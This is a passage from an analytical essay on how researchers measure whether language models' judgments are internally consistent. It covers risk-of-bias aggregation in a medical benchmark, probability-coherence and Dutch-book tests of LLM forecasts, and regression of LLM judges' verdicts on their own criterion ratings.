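Huang and colleagues describe the fall from 98.88% to 45.13% as a catastrophic "Error Compounding Effect". Most of it is what anyone should expect from requiring many checks to succeed at once. Gemini's consistency in the five domains was 95.13%, 58.48%, 87.91%, 97.47% and 99.10%. If failures in different domains were unrelated, the share of assessments with all five ratings consistent would be

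0.9513 × 0.5848 × 0.8791 × 0.9747 × 0.9910 ≈ 0.472

The actual share was 46.75%. For the other nine models, the same multiplication is also within about five percentage points of the actual figure. These measures aren't designed to detect whether a mistake in one step causes mistakes in the next, though the word "compounding" might suggest that it does. Each check takes the model's own earlier answers as given, so a model that misreads a trial can still pass all the later checks.

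Nearly all the failures occurred at the domain step. The percentages correspond to 259 assessments that passed all five domain checks and 250 that passed every check, so only nine passed the domain checks but failed any of the other eleven. About two-thirds of the domain mismatches were in Domain 2, which covers departures from the intended treatment. Without that domain, the product would be 80.8%.

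Another team, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), found signs of the same weakness in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*. For the 20 trials assessed for the effect of adhering to a treatment, the model's direct Domain 2 ratings matched the human reviewers' 55% of the time, while ratings derived from its answers to the signalling questions matched 95% of the time. At least 40% of its direct ratings must therefore have differed from what its own answers implied.

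Gemini's near-perfect aggregation score, by contrast, is weak evidence of coherence. The prompt for the overall rating lists the model's five domain ratings and leaves out the trial, so the model only has to combine five labels.

Gemini's domain consistency rate of 87.61% conflicts with the earlier count of 635 domain ratings, out of 2,769, where the direct rating was right and the derived one wrong. Huang and colleagues count another 170 where only the derived rating was right. The two ratings must differ in all 805 cases, but the consistency rate allows only about 343 differences. The counts also imply that direct ratings were about 17 percentage points more accurate, while the paper's accuracy table puts the derived ratings ahead, at 70.8% against 67.9%. The consistency rate is compatible with the accuracy table, so the 635 is probably wrong.

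### When the rule is wrong

A *misspecified* rule, one that differs from the standard it is supposed to represent, produces false alarms. Gemini failed only two of its 554 aggregation checks, and one of those failures must be the trial discussed earlier, which it rated "high" with four domains at "some concerns" and one at "low". Cochrane's full guidance allows that verdict if the concerns together are serious enough.

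The worst-domain rule appears in the summary at the start of the Cochrane handbook chapter by Higgins and colleagues, but the detailed table later in the chapter also permits "high" when concerns in several domains substantially lower confidence in the result. *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* (Moore, Higgins and Dwan, 2023) calls this an "optional over-ride". The full guidance therefore allows Gemini's verdict. Whether the four concerns were serious enough to justify it depends on the trial and can't be determined from the labels alone.

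Some published reviews replace this discretion with their own fixed rules, which differ between reviews. *Comparing the efficacy of chlorhexidine and povidone-iodine for surgical site disinfection* rates a trial "high" if both randomisation and outcome measurement raise some concerns. *Effects of strength training on functional ambulation following knee replacement* rates a trial "high" if multiple domains raise some concerns. *Impact of exercise interventions on physical fitness in breast cancer patients* is more lenient, rating a trial "low" when only one domain raises some concerns.

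For the trial in the example, the experts had rated only two domains "some concerns": randomisation and selection of the reported result. The rules give these overall ratings:

| Rule | From Gemini's domain ratings | From the experts' domain ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Worst domain | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Cochrane's full guidance | Some concerns or high | Some concerns or high |
| Chlorhexidine review | High | Some concerns |
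| Strength-training review | High | High |
| Exercise review | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| *Actual overall rating* | *High* | *Some concerns* |

Gemini violates two of the five rules. The experts violate one, the strength-training rule.

A rule that is too strict can also distort comparisons between models. Llama 3.3 70B matched the worst-domain rule every time, while GPT 5.1 departed from it in 24 of 626 assessments. If GPT 5.1 chose "high" in all 24 because of several concerns, it may have followed the full guidance as well as Llama did. Counting only verdicts milder than the worst domain would avoid this problem.

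An error in the domain rule would matter much more, because most of the failures are violations of that rule. In the paper's example, participants and staff knew who was receiving which treatment. Gemini answered that the trial context had caused no departures from the intended treatment and that the analysis was appropriate, then rated Domain 2 "low". Huang and colleagues say those answers lead to "some concerns", but Cochrane's full guidance, by Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, assigns this combination to "low". Moore and colleagues also warn human reviewers not to assume that a lack of blinding means bias. Gemini's rating therefore followed from its answers, and the paper's explanation of the supposed error was wrong.

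If the benchmark's scoring program contains the same mistake, many of the Domain 2 failures could be false alarms. Removing every Domain 2 failure would raise the expected share of assessments with five consistent domain ratings from 47% to 81%. The accuracy results don't settle whether the program has the mistake. A faulty algorithm should make the derived ratings match the experts less often than the direct ratings do. That happened for GPT 5.1 in Domain 2 (45.7% against 65.0%), but Gemini's derived ratings matched more often (67.5% against 56.1%).

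The example of an atomic violation has a different problem. One question asks whether there is evidence that missing data did not bias the result. Gemini answered "no information" and then answered a second question, which applies only after "no" or "probably no". LogiMed-RoB counts this as a violation, on the grounds that Gemini should have skipped the second question. But the 2019 guidance doesn't offer "no information" as an answer to the first question. A reviewer who found no such evidence would answer "no" or "probably no" and would then have to answer the second, as Gemini did. Gemini's answer to the first question isn't an option on Cochrane's form, but the benchmark permits it.

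So none of the paper's three examples of Gemini contradicting itself clearly shows a contradiction. The benchmark's totals may still be right, since three cases are very few and the program may apply the correct tables, but the scoring is worth checking. Cochrane publishes its decision tables, so a researcher can run every row through the scoring program and compare the results before testing any model. Comparing a sample of the reported violations with the original guidance would catch other errors, including prompts that misstate the conditions. For example, on Cochrane's form, reviewers answer whether departures from treatment affected the outcome only if they have answered that there were, or probably were, such departures. LogiMed-RoB's prompt also requires an answer after "no information", so a model that followed Cochrane's version would fail the benchmark's check.

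### Pooling repeated answers

Researchers who repeat questions to measure noise may then pool the answers, and pooling can create a contradiction that no single run contained. Suppose a model answers three related questions in each of three runs, and a researcher takes the majority answer to each question.

| | P | Q | P and Q | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
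| Run 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Theorists of group decision-making call this the *discursive dilemma*. It can arise when each member of a committee holds consistent views but the committee votes on every question separately. Here the three members are runs of the same model. The model may have been unsure about P and Q but followed the rule in every run.

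Pooling can also hide real contradictions. If the three runs were yes–yes–no, yes–no–yes and no–yes–yes, each would break the rule, but the majority answer to each question would be "yes", which is consistent.

The worst-domain rule can have the same problem. Suppose each of three runs rates one domain "high" and the others "low", and the "high" domain is different each time. Every run then rates the trial "high" overall, correctly under the rule. But the majority rating is "low" in every domain and "high" overall, which looks like a serious violation.

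The remedy is to check each run against the rule, then report the share of runs that pass. Researchers can still pool the answers for other purposes, but they shouldn't judge the model's consistency from the pooled set.

This works only if the answers in a run belong together, as they do when they come from one conversation. If each question has its own conversation, the researcher has to decide which answers to group, and chance alone can produce contradictions. All three runs in the table are consistent, but if each of the three answers were drawn from a randomly chosen run, 13 of the 27 possible combinations would break the rule. A study that uses separate conversations therefore needs to measure how often each answer changes when the question is repeated, and calculate how many violations those changes alone would cause.

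## Checking final probabilities against the laws of probability

Because a probability can violate a rule by a little or a lot, researchers can measure how far a model's answers are from consistency instead of only counting violations, which is all that categorical verdicts allow. The laws of probability define consistency, but researchers still have to choose which events to ask about and how to measure a violation, and both choices affect the results.

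### The identities

Five laws connect a final probability to its parts. P(B given A) is the probability that B would have if A were certain.

| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Complement | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) |
| Chain rule | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) |
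| Total probability | P(X) = P(z) × P(X given z) + P(not z) × P(X given not z) |

Suppose a model puts the chance of an interest rate cut (z) at 0.3. It puts the chance that house prices will rise (X) at 0.8 if there is a cut and 0.2 if there isn't. The implied verdict is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

If the model answers 0.55 when asked directly, the verdict has log-odds of 0.20 and the implied verdict has log-odds of −0.49. The residual is 0.69, so the verdict's odds are about twice what the components imply.

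The identity also narrows down where the error could be. The model could justify 0.55 by raising either the chance of a cut to 0.58 or the chance of a price rise if there is no cut to 0.44. Changing only the 0.8 would not be enough, because even raising it to 1 would bring the total to only 0.44.

### Early tests and human conjunction errors

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using such rules to test models whose answers nobody can verify. They tried this on chess engines, legal judgments and forecasts of events years away. When they asked language models for the probabilities of an event and its negation, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

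Fluri and colleagues also tested Bayes' rule. It follows from applying the chain rule in both directions, and it requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(B) × P(A given B). GPT-4 had a "strong" violation, meaning a score above 0.2, on 59% of the Bayes' rule questions and 11% of the negation questions. These rates aren't comparable because the Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of 0.04 was therefore enough to reach the threshold, while negation required a difference of 0.2.

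People break these laws too. In the Linda problem, which *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reprints, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although she can't be both without being a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

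Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for human-like errors in four models, including GPT-4. They didn't use the Linda problem. They took 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather, asked about each event and various combinations, and put the answers into expressions that should equal zero. Two of these were:

- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
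- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

For people's estimates, the first expression averages about zero and the second is positive. The models' estimates had the same pattern. One explanation is that the judge pulls every estimate towards one half, as someone with little evidence might. Suppose the judge reports 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1, and the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.1 for both, 0.7 for either and 0.4 for B without A. The first expression becomes 0.34 + 0.50 − 0.18 − 0.66 = 0, because the extra 0.1 is added twice and subtracted twice. The second becomes 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.66 = 0.10, because the extra 0.1 is added twice but subtracted only once.

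A uniform pull can't explain the conjunction fallacy by itself, because it doesn't change the order of the estimates. In the example, the estimate for "both" is still lower than the estimate for A (0.18 against 0.34). Reversing the order would require either a stronger pull on the conjunction than on its parts or random variation.

Newer models don't all misjudge conjunctions in the same direction. Some of Potash's puzzles concern a claim that is true only if several smaller claims are all true. When these puzzles stated every probability in numbers, Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts were on average 0.22 log-odds higher than the probabilities of the smaller claims implied. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts were 0.32 lower than implied when the puzzles used words like "usually" instead.

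### De Finetti's theorem and the Dutch-book measure

Checking one identity at a time can miss inconsistencies that involve many answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to each of three outcomes, of which at most one can happen. Any two of these probabilities add up to 0.8, which is allowed, but all three add up to 1.2, which is above the limit of 1.

De Finetti's theorem gives a test that covers every identity at once. The test treats each stated probability as a price. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.40, anyone can buy a ticket from the model, or sell one to it, for 40 cents. The ticket pays $1 if the event happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of these trades that earns the trader a profit whatever happens. By the theorem, no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all the stated probabilities. So if a model's answers allow no Dutch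 book, no other test of the same answers can find them incoherent, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied the theorem to forecasts of stock returns. They measured the next day's return in standard deviations and divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges are the *atoms*, the most specific outcomes that the questions distinguish, and exactly one of them will occur. An *event* is any combination of atoms, such as a return between −1 and 1.

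In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. A trader could buy a $1 ticket on each of the first two events and sell a $1 ticket on the third:

| Actual return | Gain on first ticket | Gain on second ticket | Gain on ticket sold | Total |
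|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Any other | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

The trader makes 3.34 cents in every case. The three tickets have a total stake of $3, so the guaranteed profit is about 0.011 per unit staked.

To find the best Dutch book, a computer searches over all possible stakes:

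guaranteed profit = maximum over stakes b of the minimum over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative if the trader sells. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 otherwise. The sum is the trader's profit in atom j. The minimum is the profit in the worst case, and the limit on total stakes prevents the trader from increasing it just by betting more. This is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

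The guaranteed profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. It equals the smallest number d such that changing each answer by at most d could make them all coherent. In the example, d is about 0.011, because raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by that amount closes the gap of 0.0334.

To see why, suppose that a coherent set of probabilities is correct. The trader's expected profit is then the sum of each stake times the difference between the correct and stated probabilities. The stakes total at most 1, so this profit can't exceed the largest difference. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit under any coherent set, so it can't exceed the distance to the nearest one. The minimax theorem shows that the best bets reach this limit. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof and traces the result to work from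 the early 2000s.

The main practical limit is the number of atoms. One day of returns has four atoms, four days have 4⁴ = 256, and 30 unrelated yes-or-no events have over a billion. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. To test many related events, researchers have to check limited groups of them or design the questions to keep the number of atoms small.

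Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had already built a betting measure for ten separate identities, including all five in the table above. In their version, the trader bets against an automated market whose payouts depend on the logarithms of the prices, which makes errors near 0 and 1 more costly. The choice of scale can change which of two answers looks worse:

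| P(A) and P(not A) | Distance of the total from 1 | Dutch-book profit per unit staked | Profit in the logarithmic market | Size of residual in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.41 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 2.50 |

The two pairs are equally incoherent by the Dutch-book measure, but the second is much more incoherent by the two logarithmic measures. This difference matters to anyone who will act on small risks.

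### How incoherent models are

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024, mostly with 5,000 sets of related questions drawn from prediction markets and news articles. They counted a set as failed if the forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The reasoning model o1-mini failed between 18% and 66% of the sets, depending on the probability identity tested and the source of the questions.

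Newer models do better on the simplest identity, at least in some settings. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly 1. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 still gave inconsistent forecasts for complementary events when it used a news search, and they tried to reconcile them. Each question had its own search, so different evidence may explain some of the inconsistency.

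Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on 100 cases, each a single stock on a single date in late 2025. They gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but usually not its name. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one, and they asked about each event in a separate session.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Changing each of its answers by about a fifth of a percentage point would typically make the whole set coherent. This is more than rounding can explain, because the model gave four decimal places and rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average of 0.1994, so at least one of its answers would typically have to move by about 20 percentage points.

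Of the study's 365,100 answers, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers used for all their experiments on prompts. They asked each of the other 14 models the 1,400 basic questions only once. Even so, 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models differed clearly in coherence.

### Effects of the questions and the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks together. Adding 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply, raised the average profit by 0.0024. Some increase was likely whatever the model did, because the trader can always ignore the new tickets, so adding events can never lower the profit.

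To allow for this, they compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were connected. Each set contained the four ranges for one stock and four joint events. In the "linked" sets, the joint events made up one of the ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint event belonged to a different range and only had to be no more likely than that range. The profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.0010 with two stocks and by 0.0021 with two days of one stock's returns. This shows that a model can look coherent because the questions barely constrain its answers. It doesn't show that GPT-OSS-120B makes larger errors on linked events, since a small error that breaks an equation may still fall within an upper limit.

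Asking the model all 14 questions in one prompt had the opposite effect, reducing the profit almost to zero. Asking about an event and its complement together also lowered the profit, but pairing events with a weaker logical connection raised it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that beliefs collected in separate conversations often broke basic laws of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. So GPT-OSS-120B can usually produce a coherent set of probabilities when it sees every question, but this is little help to people who ask only one.

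The coherence of the answers changed with information that should not have affected it. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but instructions to count those returns and start from the proportions made them less coherent. Adding the company's name and a recent headline also made them less coherent, even though every question in the set came with the same headline.

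Irrelevant notes from the user had some of the largest effects, raising the profit as much as tenfold. The worst notes mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was about 70% or said the user felt optimistic. Notes about a phone battery at 70% and a morning coffee also had significant effects. The coffee's effect is harder to explain, but mentioning a number like 70% could easily cause incoherence if it pulls every answer towards that number, because an event and its complement can't both have a probability near 0.7.

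Dragonevskiy gives a theoretical reason why irrelevant context might change a model's probabilities. Suppose a model learns from two writers who disagree about a claim and have different styles. If it predicts their text perfectly, it will give the claim a higher probability after a prompt in the style of the writer who believes it than after one in the other writer's style. This is correct as a prediction of the text that follows, but it makes the model's answer depend on the user's writing style. Nobody has tested whether this explains the results on stocks.

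The results can also depend on how researchers obtain the probability. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 statements and their negations. Each pair's probabilities should sum to 1, but when the model wrote them out, the sums were off by 0.122 on average. When the researchers instead used the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, the sums were off by 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 cases. For Jev, a model built to return probabilities directly, the sums were off by 0.064, about five times what variation between repeated answers would produce.

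### Reasoning about a hidden fact

The stock experiments leave open how well models combine probabilities when they first have to infer one of the components. Potash tested this with the law of total probability. In one puzzle, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and their past accuracy gives clues about which of them are careful. The model has to judge the chance of closure, the chance that one particular source is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The correct answers are

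0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Other puzzles involve an unknown mechanical fault or a chain of connected claims. Some state all the relevant rates, while others use only verbal descriptions. The residuals for Potash's seven models, in log-odds, were:

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Wording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
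| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The mean residual is the average size of the mismatch, ignoring its direction. It ranges from about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 6.1 for Haiku. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus are too close to rank, but both are clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

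GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's mismatches mostly change with the wording, while Gemini's tend to persist. Half of DeepSeek's residuals are below 0.013, but it is consistently wrong on a few puzzles. Its persistent residual is higher than its mean residual because the formula for the persistent residual squares mismatches, which gives large ones extra weight.

Repeating the same question might not have revealed this. Andrews and Sarkar repeated each prompt five times and found that 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers never changed, so averaging made little difference. A model that answers a repeated prompt consistently may still answer differently when the prompt is reworded.

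The models had little trouble with the arithmetic. On the fault and news-source puzzles that stated every rate, no model's mean residual was above 0.055. The largest residuals came from chains of claims with verbal descriptions, where Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80. The same two models averaged only 0.08 and 0.11 on the fault puzzles with verbal descriptions, so they had the most difficulty when they had to combine several uncertain claims as well as turn words into numbers.

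Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens (short pieces of text), although models from different companies differ in many other ways. Within a model, hard puzzles might cause both longer reasoning and larger residuals, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question. The seven correlations between reasoning length and residual size were between −0.08 and +0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero. The differences in length arose on their own, so these results don't show whether deliberately giving a model more time to reason would help.

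### Incoherence and accuracy

If incoherence predicts error, people can use it to judge forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The evidence comes from studies that compare models with each other and studies that compare one model's answers to different questions.

Studies that compare models usually measure accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Paleka and colleagues found that more coherent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, but the strength of the relation depended on the identity tested. The correlation between chain-rule violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For negation, it was 0.60 on prediction-market questions and −0.36 on news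 questions, where more coherent forecasters tended to do worse.

Better models may simply be better at both forecasting and passing the chain-rule check. Paleka and colleagues tested this and found that error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The chain-rule check therefore seems to capture more than general ability, though there were few forecasters and the check's rank as the best of ten is partly due to chance.

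In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the rankings of the 15 models by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied a hundredfold. Some of that contrast is expected, because stock returns are so unpredictable that even an excellent forecaster would have a fairly high Brier score. Comparing the models in pairs is more informative. Only 32 of the 105 pairs differed clearly in accuracy, while 101 differed clearly in coherence. Some of the models may have learned the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

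Training a model to forecast better can improve its overall coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained on the outcomes of past events. On Paleka's checks, its violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% for conjunctions, but it got worse on some checks, notably negation.

Comparisons between questions are more useful for deciding which of a model's answers to trust. In each of Potash's seven models, questions with larger residuals tended to have larger errors in the verdict, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

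Part of the correlation between the residual and the verdict's error is arithmetic, because an error in the verdict also changes the residual. If the errors of the verdict and the implied verdict were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the size of the residual and the size of the verdict's error would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.46, even if incoherence had no other connection with error. The errors probably aren't independent, because a model that misreads a puzzle may repeat the mistake in every answer. That would weaken the arithmetic effect, so 0.46 is only a rough comparison. A large residual is still a useful warning, but the correlations don't show that incoherent reasoning causes errors.

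Comparisons of models' accuracy also partly reflect arithmetic consistency. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier theorem that any incoherent set of probabilities can be replaced by a coherent set with a better Brier score, whatever happens. Every incoherent forecast therefore contains some avoidable error. Mistral Small 3.2's 14 stock forecasts were 0.1994 away from coherence, which accounts for at least 0.003 of its Brier score and possibly much more. The Brier scores of the most and least accurate models differed by only 0.019.

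### Dogmatic forecasts and the choice of events

A forecaster who is certain of one specific outcome is perfectly coherent, because the resulting probabilities are all 0 or 1 and obey every law of probability. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass many tests. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything satisfies the checks for negation, paraphrase and total probability.

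This is a practical problem because models often report extreme confidence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model two-step questions and tested whether its confidence in each step followed the chain rule. When the model stated its confidence, the average deviation from the rule was only 0.06, mostly because the stated values were near 1, and values near 1 nearly satisfy the rule automatically (1 × 1 = 1). When they instead measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the average deviation was 0.257. Some of that must be chance, since a share based on 16 answers can easily be off by 0.1, but the stated confidence had clearly made the model look more coherent than it was.

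The model passed one test by being nearly certain, but the same habit made it badly fail another test that used a different set of events. On factual questions, it often gave several different answers across its 16 attempts and was nearly certain of each. Its confidence in all the different answers to a question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average.

Training can produce this kind of coherence too. Dragonevskiy trained models by penalising them for bets that an opponent could exploit. In the largest model (7 billion parameters), incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model also became nearly certain about most items. You can't see this from a coherence score alone, so it helps to report how spread out the probabilities are, and accuracy where outcomes are available. When Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen, they handled the same problem by checking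 pairs of questions on which the two had similar confidence.

Coherence scores also depend on which events the researcher includes. In the house-price example, a researcher who asked only for the two conditional probabilities would have to accept any verdict between 0.2 and 0.8, including 0.55. The contradiction appears only when the researcher also asks for the probability of the rate cut. Scores from studies with different questions therefore can't be ranked against each other, even if they all use the Dutch-book measure.

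## Regressing overall scores on component scores

The laws of probability don't determine how much an essay's overall grade should depend on its argument and how much on its style. If nobody has fixed the weights, a researcher can estimate them by policy capturing, which here means regressing the model's overall scores on its own component scores, and then measure how well the estimated rule predicts verdicts on new cases. Published values of R² range from about 0.1 to 0.93. Incoherence is only one of several possible causes of a low R², and high values are easy to get.

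### Fitting the rule

The researcher collects component scores and verdicts on the same cases, preferably in separate sessions, and turns any labels into numbers. If the model compares two responses, "A is much better" might become 5 and "B is much better" 1. This assumes equal steps between labels, so another coding is worth trying too.

The simplest model is linear, like the equation for the teacher's grades. The quadratic model adds a square for each component and a product for each pair:

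overall = b₀ + b₁ × argument + b₂ × style + b₃ × argument² + b₄ × style² + b₅ × argument × style

The squared terms allow for diminishing returns, and the product term allows a good argument to count for more in an essay that is easy to follow. With five components, the linear model has five terms besides the constant, and the quadratic model has 20.

Extra terms never make the fit worse on the cases used for fitting, even if the terms are meaningless. If 20 random numbers described each of 101 essays, a regression on those numbers would on average "explain" 20% of the variance in the grades. The researcher should therefore fit the weights on some cases and compute R² on others:

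held-out R² = 1 − Σ(verdict − predicted verdict)² ÷ Σ(verdict − average verdict)²

A common way to compute held-out R² is five-fold cross-validation, which splits the cases into five groups and predicts each group with weights fitted on the other four. Responses to the same question should stay in one group. Otherwise, the regression can learn about a question from some responses and use that to predict the others, which inflates R². Held-out R² can be negative, which means the regression predicts worse than guessing the average.

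If the quadratic model predicts held-out cases clearly better than the linear one, the judge isn't simply adding up the component scores. Otherwise, the linear model is enough. Each model's held-out performance also needs to be compared with the noise ceiling.

### Schematic adherence

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known use of this method on language models. It studies Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. A judge model compares each model's response with one from a fixed baseline model, and the benchmark ranks models by the results.

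The judge's prompt named five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In a single reply, the judge rated the two responses on each criterion, considered how much each criterion should count for the task, and gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Feuer and colleagues regressed the verdicts on the five ratings, using a linear and a quadratic model, and took the higher R² as the judge's *schematic adherence*. The last column below gives the share of criterion ratings that their program couldn't extract from the replies.

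| Judge | Linear R² | Quadratic R² | Unexplained variance | Unreadable ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–16.7% |

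Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges don't apply the rubric they are given. The result is striking because the judge's own five ratings were in its context when it gave the verdict. But the judges tested are old models, from 2024 and early 2025, and the measure has several weaknesses.

The quadratic model includes the linear one as a special case, so its R² can't be lower on the judgments used for fitting. Taking the higher of the two R² values is therefore unnecessary, and the unexplained variance in the table is always one minus the quadratic R². Fitting and scoring on the same judgments inflates R² only slightly here. With 500 questions and about ten models, there are about 5,000 judgments, so 20 useless terms would raise R² by only about 0.004. The quadratic terms raised it by 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably capture a small but real effect.

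The instruction to weigh the criteria afresh for each task is a bigger problem. Suppose a judge follows it perfectly, basing its verdict entirely on correctness for half the questions and entirely on style for the other half. If the two ratings are unrelated and vary equally, the best single set of weights gives each one half, and the R² is only 0.5. Quadratic terms don't raise it, because the regression doesn't include the type of question. Feuer and colleagues define a separate measure of how much the weights vary between groups of questions, but their headline figures are based on one rule for all questions.

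Another of their findings complicates that explanation, however. For most pairs of criteria, the ratings had rank correlations above 0.93, which Feuer and colleagues take to mean that the judges could hardly tell the criteria apart. If individual judgments had a correlation of 0.93, the R² in the example would be 0.97 instead of 0.5, because it would barely matter which criterion the judge used. So if the reported correlations apply to individual judgments, the verdicts must have departed from all five criteria at once. But the correlations may instead be between each model's average ratings, which usually correlate much more strongly than single judgments do.

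### Unreadable replies, noise and missing criteria

When the program couldn't extract a rating or verdict, Feuer and colleagues scored it as "no preference". For some ratings this doesn't matter. GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety ratings were unreadable 33% of the time, often because it had written "N/A", which amounts to a tie when the question is harmless. But scoring a lost verdict as a tie creates a mismatch with the component ratings that wasn't in the judge's answer.

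Losing verdicts at the rates in the table couldn't alone produce the lowest fits. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow its ratings exactly and average out at a tie. If a random 17% of them are turned into ties, R² falls from 1 to 0.83. The program would have to lose 90% of the verdicts to bring R² down to 0.1 this way. However, the published failure rates cover only the five criteria, not the verdict. The prompt asked for criterion ratings in double round brackets and the verdict in double square brackets, so a judge could easily get one format right and the other wrong. Apart from GPT-3.5-Turbo, judges with more unreadable ratings also tended to have lower fits. The obvious check is to rerun the regression without the unreadable replies.

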